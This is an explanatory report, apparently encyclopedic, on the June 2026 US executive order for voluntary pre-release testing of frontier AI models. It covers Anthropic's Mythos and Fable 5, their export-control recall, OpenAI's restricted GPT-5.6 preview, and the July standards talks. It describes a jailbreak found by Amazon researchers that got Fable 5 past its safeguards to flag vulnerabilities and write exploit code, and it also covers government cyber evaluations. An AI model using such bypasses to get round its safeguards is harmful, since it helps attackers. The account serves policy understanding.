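# The July 2026 talks between the US government and AI companies on voluntary standards for releasing advanced models

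## The executive order of June 2026 and how it came about

In the summer of 2026 the US government and the country's leading AI companies negotiated voluntary standards for releasing advanced AI models. The Financial Times reported on July 1 that the government's talks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were at an advanced stage. The government held the talks to carry out an executive order that President Donald Trump had signed on June 2. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to work with the developers to design a way for the government to test certain models before their release. The White House declared the resulting framework complete in early August and has not published it.

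People still disagree about whether the companies were free to refuse and whether a few weeks of government testing reduces any risk. The answers depend partly on the wording of the order, which the press has often misreported, and on the odd way it came about.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Such a model can become good at hacking without being built for it, because a model that reads and writes code well can also find mistakes in code, including some that let intruders in.

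On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had in a few weeks found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos also wrote exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of flaws. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take control of the machine.

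The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of exercises, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". It solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could do before April 2025. The institute also tested it in a simulated company network where a full takeover takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of a human's time by the institute's estimate. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, though many real systems fit that description.

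Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model.

The news alarmed officials in Washington. That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). By May the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, was testing the model, according to people who spoke to Defense One (*‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). The testing was awkward because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a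 "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, in a dispute over how the military could use its models.

Some of the alarm was about control, because a private company had built something with obvious military uses and was deciding by itself who could have it. The White House soon intervened and, according to press reports, stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as ad hoc licensing of a single model. OpenAI shared GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, with a wider circle of partners without the same scrutiny. In May, a company could not have told from these two cases what rule it was supposed to follow.

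### The testing agreements that already existed

Government testing of unreleased models was nothing new. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. As NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* sets out, they gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, so that its staff could study the risks and suggest improvements. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses the unit.)

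The institute came out of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). The administration kept the institute but restructured it and dropped "safety" from its name (Fortune, 2026), renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can test what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

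Five of the largest American developers had already agreed to pre-release review, meaning government testing of a model before its developer releases it. But CAISI lacked the security agencies' inside knowledge. Kahn notes that its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills found elsewhere in government. A former federal official told CyberScoop, in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that in earlier reviews the companies had given the agencies a lot of guidance and explained what to expect from a model, but that the agencies now felt ready to do the testing themselves.

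CAISI had a weaker standing within the government than its list of partners suggests. Six days after the May announcement, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed the security test details from its site.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

Some officials wanted compulsory review. Early in May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, answered on social media that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". According to sources quoted in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026), members of the administration also considered a draft that would have required early government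 access to new models, and some wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. These ideas did not last long. *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that by May 8 the draft did not require government approval.

The fight over who would do the testing lasted longer. National security aides wanted a larger role for the intelligence agencies, while Commerce officials wanted to keep the work at CAISI. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quotes one person describing it as a "knife fight". At one point the White House proposed an AI evaluation centre within the intelligence community, which Commerce resisted.

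Bessent had a separate quarrel with Sean Cairncross, who heads the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cybersecurity policy. According to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure, and the two disagreed about who was responsible for what.

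On May 19 ONCD briefed AI companies on the planned order. *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Srivastava, 2026) reports that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a smaller American developer. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated that they favoured the plan. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of May 21, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

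David Sacks, who had stepped down in March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called the president to warn that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing. Kahn writes that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks had attended official briefings that week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites another explanation from Politico, that the best-known chief executives could not come and were sending deputies.

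In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) worried most about the lack of any process for settling such disagreements. An order that officials from several agencies had negotiated for weeks had collapsed after a few calls. Frazier and Rozenshtein also thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, and the text supports that view.

### Draft and signed text compared

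The order was back within two weeks. Wiles took charge of a group that wanted to revive it, and Bessent and Cairncross, who usually disagreed, both supported the effort, Wired reported in *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. Trump signed the order on June 2 without a ceremony, and the Federal Register published it as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

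Most of the signed order's wording is identical to that of the leaked May draft, which Gizmodo printed in full. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to a client memo from BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. A strong practical argument against 90 days was that long reviews would have overlapped. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months.

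The other substantive change concerns whom the agencies designing the framework must consult. The draft named the director of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, while the signed order names the Secretary of Commerce, "through" that director. The change therefore raised Commerce's existing role to cabinet level. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged that Sacks had delayed the order but that Trump then signed practically the same document.

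The leaked draft calls its framework voluntary and contains the same clause against compulsory licensing, word for word, as the order that Trump signed. Several accounts nonetheless claim that the industry defeated a mandatory scheme. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, for instance, contrasts the signed order with a draft that it wrongly says included a "90-day mandatory pre-release review". Srivastava's report on the ONCD briefing mentions a duty to notify the government of major releases, which is also absent from the leaked draft. The most likely source of the confusion is the compulsory version that officials discussed earlier in the spring and had dropped by the time of the ceremony.

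### What Section 3 provides

Most of the order is about the government's own defences. Section 2 directs agencies to protect their networks and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 4 covers prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

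Section 3 makes three departments responsible for pre-release review: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Department of Commerce. Their deadline was August 1, 60 days after June 2.

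The agencies' first job is to build a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War, but not Commerce. The order gives no indication of how high the threshold should be, and officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall outside the definition.

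Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but called giving one official this much discretion a "dangerous precedent". He said in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) that a government could use that discretion against a company it was quarrelling with, and he named Anthropic.

The agencies must then design, with the developers, a voluntary framework under which a developer can do the following:

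- Ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the company's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.
- Work with the government to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

In the order, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner itself and gets the model first. The remaining partners get it next and the public last, and the order sets no length for the time between those two releases. Most reports instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. O'Brien, for example, writes of vetting "for up to a month before their public release".

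For example, Anthropic's partners were using Mythos by early April, and the company released a public version with more safeguards in the second week of June, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions. Had the order been in force, the government's 30 days would have ended before the partners got the model, about two months before the public did. A developer could therefore follow the order fully and still keep a covered model off the general market for much longer than a month. The order also leaves open what happens when a developer skips the partner stage and releases to everyone at once.

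Section 3 also leaves open the larger question of what happens if the NSA tests a model and finds it alarming. It gives the government no power to delay the release and doesn't require the developer to change anything. Before the cancelled ceremony, Mitchell's sources had correctly predicted that the order would put off this question.

Section 3 ends with a clause that the drafters wrote to reassure people like Sacks. Under the clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limits what Section 3 can justify but not the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet from the day of the signing, repeats the assurance but omits the 30 days.

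### Who was in charge

The order changed more for the agencies than for the companies. All five developers with CAISI agreements were already submitting models for testing, so CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it largely as an expansion of existing practice to more of the government. The NSA gained the most, since it now decided which models the order covered. The Treasury, which has little history in computer security, got a lead role in the framework and the clearinghouse, apparently because Bessent had pushed hardest for a response to Mythos. The order names ONCD only as an office to consult, although ONCD had run the May briefing and later circulated the draft framework. CISA formally shared the lead, but had lost about a third of its staff since the start of Trump's second term.

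The order does not mention CAISI. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the unit to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Some in the administration complained that the order was giving a new group the work CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's summary of that report. The unit's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists a June 16 assessment of a Chinese model, so the pause either had exceptions or did not last. The unit's new name follows a September 29 order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. According to the same NIST page, the unit leads unclassified evaluations, which leaves the secret benchmark to others.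 In October the White House was planning to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, citing poor coordination with Commerce, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

In mid-June, with about six weeks left to write the framework, the people responsible for it still disagreed about who should lead the work. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on June 18 that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved, and that a new dispute with Anthropic had deepened his clash with Bessent.

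## How the government held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had shared the April preview. Three days later the Commerce Department forced both off the market. By the end of the month, the White House had also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Agencies were still designing the review that the order called for, so neither company had a procedure to follow.

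### A quarrel over who had Mythos

Anthropic and the government had fallen out over access to Mythos before Fable 5 was released. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that White House officials said they had threatened Anthropic with export controls over such a case, while a source close to Anthropic said it had cut off a telecoms company's access without any threat. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

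Anthropic had nevertheless tested Fable 5 with the government. The company writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. It maintains that the government explicitly approved the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports only that the authorities raised no objection. No rule defined what counted as approval, so each side could sincerely remember the same conversations differently. Administration officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, although the order's framework was voluntary and did not yet exist.

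### The jailbreak and the directive

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found one that led Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up by chance on a White House call about something else. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a request for feedback. Jassy also stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

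On the morning of June 12 Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross and others met to discuss the model. Officials then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful capabilities. The officials were not persuaded. One told Cai and Haslett that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said afterwards that Amodei had refused to act and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. The source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused.

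The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or remove the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by the Miami Herald. He did not describe the jailbreak. The jailbreak alone would not explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, because it concerned Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 had deliberately been released with fewer of them. The earlier quarrel better explains that decision. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter,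 who said officials had acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what the jailbreak had made possible. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reports that every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it is specific enough for others to check. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities but gave reporters no comparable detail.

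Both sides may have been right about the facts. Amazon's method did get past a safeguard, and the information the model gave was available elsewhere. They disagreed about how to treat a safeguard that had failed within two days of release. Anthropic saw a minor failure of the kind it had predicted at launch. Officials had just learned that the same underlying model could break into almost anything, so they had some reason to worry that the next failure might be more serious.

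### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of such a letter on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere.

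The second half of that requirement comes from the "deemed export" rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The requirement therefore applied to a German student in Boston as well as a customer in Berlin, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawyers dispute whether answering someone's prompts is an export, but Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, and Anthropic obeyed.

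The directive did not forbid Americans from using the models, but to serve only them, Anthropic needed a reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had none, and no time to build one because the directive took effect immediately. Any answer to an unidentified user could have been a violation. Mythos 5 had few customers, which should have made checking easier, but those organisations also employ foreign nationals.

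Officials had asked Amodei by telephone that day to withdraw Fable 5, and they got nearly that result through a rule about foreigners. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How Anthropic got its models back

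Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The same day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts say no developer knows how to build them.

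The two sides made progress after they began to discuss how to judge a jailbreak's severity. Fortune (2026) reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, who said they would lift the controls once the company had addressed their security concerns. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

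He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter for the New York Times, list what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- Look for security risks in the models and deal with them.
- Work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models.
- Tell the government about any malicious activity.

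Commerce can reconsider if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. The reported terms do not require safeguards that nobody can bypass, so officials seem to have dropped that demand. In return, they obtained a promise about models Anthropic had not yet built. Such cooperation was voluntary under the June order, but for Anthropic it was now one of the terms for getting its products back.

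As a modest technical fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. It stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but also interrupts more harmless coding work. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic writes that they found both "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers did not think Fable 5 was poorly protected when it was recalled.

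Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Neither the government nor the companies had an agreed scale in June. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to make usable and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's results are right.

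### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had discussed it at the White House in early June. ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request to an American company before a launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

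OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety policy.

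Altman told his staff about the request on June 24. Lutnick warned him the same day against going ahead without the agreement of more agencies, though Lutnick's own department had imposed the controls on Anthropic without an interagency review. The next day, Altman wrote in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

The limited preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's public announcement was less direct, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman's memo was franker and agrees with the press reports. OpenAI also said publicly that such a process should not "become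 the long-term default", and Altman posted that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and late that night OpenAI announced that it would release the model on July 9. A White House official objected to the word "clearance" and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI, however, said it had received a green light (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the discussions but did not specify them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra testing found anything important. He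 approved of government testing in principle, provided the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

### How long the delays were

| Model and restriction | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, unavailable to all users | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| Mythos 5, unavailable until the first partners were approved | June 12 | June 26 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6, available only to approved partners | June 26 | July 9 | 13 |

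All three figures are below the June order's 30 days, but the 30 days cover the period before any outside partner receives a model. For GPT-5.6, that period was the month or so before June 26 when OpenAI previewed the model to officials. OpenAI therefore used roughly the full 30 days and then waited another 13, so the public got the model about six weeks after officials first saw it. The early previews included meetings and may have involved less than full access for testing. OpenAI has not said when it would have launched without the request, so 13 days is only an estimate of how long the request delayed the launch.

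The comparison hardly applies to Fable 5, which was unavailable for 19 days after its release, because the order has no procedure for recalling a model. A recall also does more damage than a late launch, since customers have already begun to rely on the product. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public when Fable 5, its newest product, was recalled.

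### A directive and a request

Anthropic received a signed letter that cited a statute and threatened prosecution. Lawyers could read the letter, and an identifiable official could withdraw it. By June 23 someone had challenged it in court. OpenAI received a request with no published text and no stated penalty. The request gave officials finer control than the letter had, because they could consider customers one at a time. When the request ended, the White House denied having given permission for anything.

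The government had relied on a request before. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the company could in theory have ignored the request, at the risk of worsening an already poor relationship. OpenAI had a more concrete example of the risk, because the government made its request to OpenAI less than two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to a company that argued.

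In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) thought that the OpenAI case settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The case did show that other companies would face restrictions too, but the government still treated the two companies very differently. Anthropic lost a product it was already selling, while OpenAI postponed a launch. Some of the difference arose because OpenAI's model was not yet on the market, and some came from Anthropic's bad relations with the administration.

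### The industry's reaction in late June

Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier, but he now warned that the country would deviate from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky expected investors to value AI companies less if officials could delay their best products. "The AI party now has a hall monitor," he told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). In Europe, some lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch".

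Few of the people reporters interviewed wanted the government to withdraw altogether. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, called its involvement "super important". Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group representing some of the leading AI companies, wanted a "formal process" instead of one-off licences.

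Companies were reluctant to press the government in public. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, industry representatives feared that demanding answers might subject them to export controls. An adviser who works with major developers described them as "walking on eggshells". Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, blamed the government's failure to hire experts in advance and called the result an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". Both companies' models were on general release within two weeks, so this was an overstatement, but nobody outside the government could have known that at the time.

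OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" under the June order. Anthropic had written on the night of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Congress would have to pass such a statute, while the order's framework was due by August 1. A source told Axios that by June 27 Anthropic was already discussing with officials a formal policy for reviewing models before release.

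## The July talks: who took part and what was on the table

The Financial Times published its report on July 1, the day Fable 5 became available again, while GPT-5.6 was still in its limited preview. Méndez summarised the article for Reuters the same day, writing that the government might announce the standards as early as the following week. The headline, which Byoviral's *White House accelerates plans for AI model standards* (2026) reproduces, also suggested quick progress, but the companies waited until August.

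### What the newspaper's sources added to the order

The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the story at first. The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond immediately, and Google declined to comment. A later version of the Reuters story, published in Business Recorder as *US in talks with AI companies for voluntary model standards, FT reports*, cites Reuters' own source, who confirmed that Google was talking to the government about its next coding models and was also involved in wider discussions on industry standards. This supports the claim that the talks existed and that Google took part, but only the Financial Times' sources said that the talks were at an advanced stage and that an announcement was near.

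The next day, 金融界 published a fuller paraphrase of the article in Chinese, *最快下周公布！白宫加速制定AI模型发布标准* (2026). It lists three subjects under discussion: the capability threshold for a frontier model, the length of a review, and the safety tests companies would have to complete before a release. Méndez adds a fourth, who could have access to the models in the United States and abroad. Much of this repeated the June order, but some went further.

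| Subject | June order | Reports of July 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Benchmarks for advanced models, and where to set the threshold |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Timelines for review and release |
| Tests | A classified cyber benchmark | Safety tests for companies to complete before release |
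| Access in the US | Trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together | Rules on who can use the models |
| Access abroad | Not among the listed parts of the framework | Rules on who can use the models, possibly extending to allies |
| Timing | Framework due by August 1 | Announcement possible in the week of July 6 |

Other outlets soon mixed up the reported talks with the order. For example, The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) describes a "reported framework" in which officials could designate a covered frontier model and negotiate access to it, but both ideas come from Section 3 of the order. The article also states that companies could decline to take part without penalty. The order's text contains no penalty, but the Financial Times' sources had apparently given no such assurance.

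### The participants

The article named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 names CAISI and the NSA on the government side and expects both to help set the standards and supervise them. The order had made the NSA's involvement unavoidable. CAISI's role is more surprising because the order doesn't mention it, but it already had testing agreements with the companies and was running extra tests on GPT-5.6 at about that time. The site's list of agencies is probably incomplete, since it omits the Treasury and CISA.

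When ONCD circulated the draft later in July, it still had no clear authority over the other agencies. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that as of August 5 the White House had still not put any one department or official in charge of dealing with companies on AI regulation. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together. This was a practical problem for the companies because a developer could reach an understanding with Cairncross's office and still face export controls from Lutnick's department.

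The group of companies seems to have shrunk since the spring. ONCD's May briefing included cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks, according to The Information. Many of those businesses would depend on early access to protect their own systems, but the July reports name only developers as parties to the talks. Microsoft and xAI, which also had CAISI agreements, may have been among the companies the reports did not name. Meta had no such agreement, and The Next Web calls it the last major holdout on security reviews before release.

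### What the companies said and wanted

OpenAI was the most openly supportive. Its spokesperson said the company backed a government-coordinated safety framework so that it could release future models more widely at a manageable risk. Anthropic said it would work with the government, Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for evaluating and releasing models. Those three companies were also helping Anthropic draft the jailbreak scale, so it may have meant mainly that project. 金融界 reported both statements.

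Google had the most immediate use for a rule because it was preparing to release coding models with stronger cyber capabilities than its earlier ones, and officials had just held back two competitors' models over that kind of capability. Noqta's *White House Nears Voluntary AI Release Framework With OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic* (2026) claims that one Google model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, launched in July without restrictions because it scored below the cyber threshold that had triggered the other reviews. This evidence is weak because Noqta got its account of the Financial Times article from another newsletter, and the order's threshold was not due until August. Any cut-off that officials applied to Google in early July was informal.

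The three companies disagreed about what should come after a voluntary arrangement. 高 reports that OpenAI wanted Congress to set one national standard that would replace state laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested first getting California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt for the whole country. Anthropic wanted compulsory tests, independent evaluation and for the government to be able to block dangerous models. It opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, proposed an independent body, with industry support and federal supervision, to verify voluntary safety audits. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had also suggested testing that would start out voluntary and might later become a condition of release.

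A voluntary standard did not require any of them to give up these aims. It also suited Altman. According to The Next Web, he had told Congress earlier in the year that he preferred funding for testing infrastructure to a formal approval system.

### Which models would count

The order had already left the NSA director to set a secret threshold for cyber capabilities, but the companies still had good reasons to care how the government would apply it.

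One choice was whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so testing it without safeguards would give both the same result. Testing each product as customers would receive it might put Fable 5 below the threshold for as long as its safeguards held. This would reward companies for building good safeguards, but the classification would then depend on safeguards that a new jailbreak could defeat. CAISI's existing practice was closer to testing without safeguards.

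The government also had to decide whether the threshold would rise as models improved. A threshold fixed at the level of Mythos Preview would have covered few models in July and many more a year later, as competitors caught up. The NSA would then have to review a growing number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would mean treating the capabilities that had alarmed Washington in April as ordinary. A threshold that rises with the best model of the day keeps the number of reviews small, but it relies on defenders having dealt with the older capabilities by the time it rises.

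Neither approach would work with a test that was too narrow. For example, a threshold based on the exploit from the Fable 5 jailbreak would have covered almost every model on the market, since even small models could reproduce the exploit in Anthropic's tests.

The secrecy of the government's tests was another issue. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to know early whether models in development were likely to fall under the framework. Developers book computing capacity and make promises to customers well before a launch, so learning in the final weeks that a model was covered would be expensive. But the government had reasons to keep the tests secret. A published benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA considered important, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold.

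As a compromise, the order lets a company ask about a particular model. It does not specify how early the company can ask, or whether a favourable answer still holds if the model improves with further training. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that finding a clear way to classify models was one of the key problems regulators still had to solve.

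### How long a review would last

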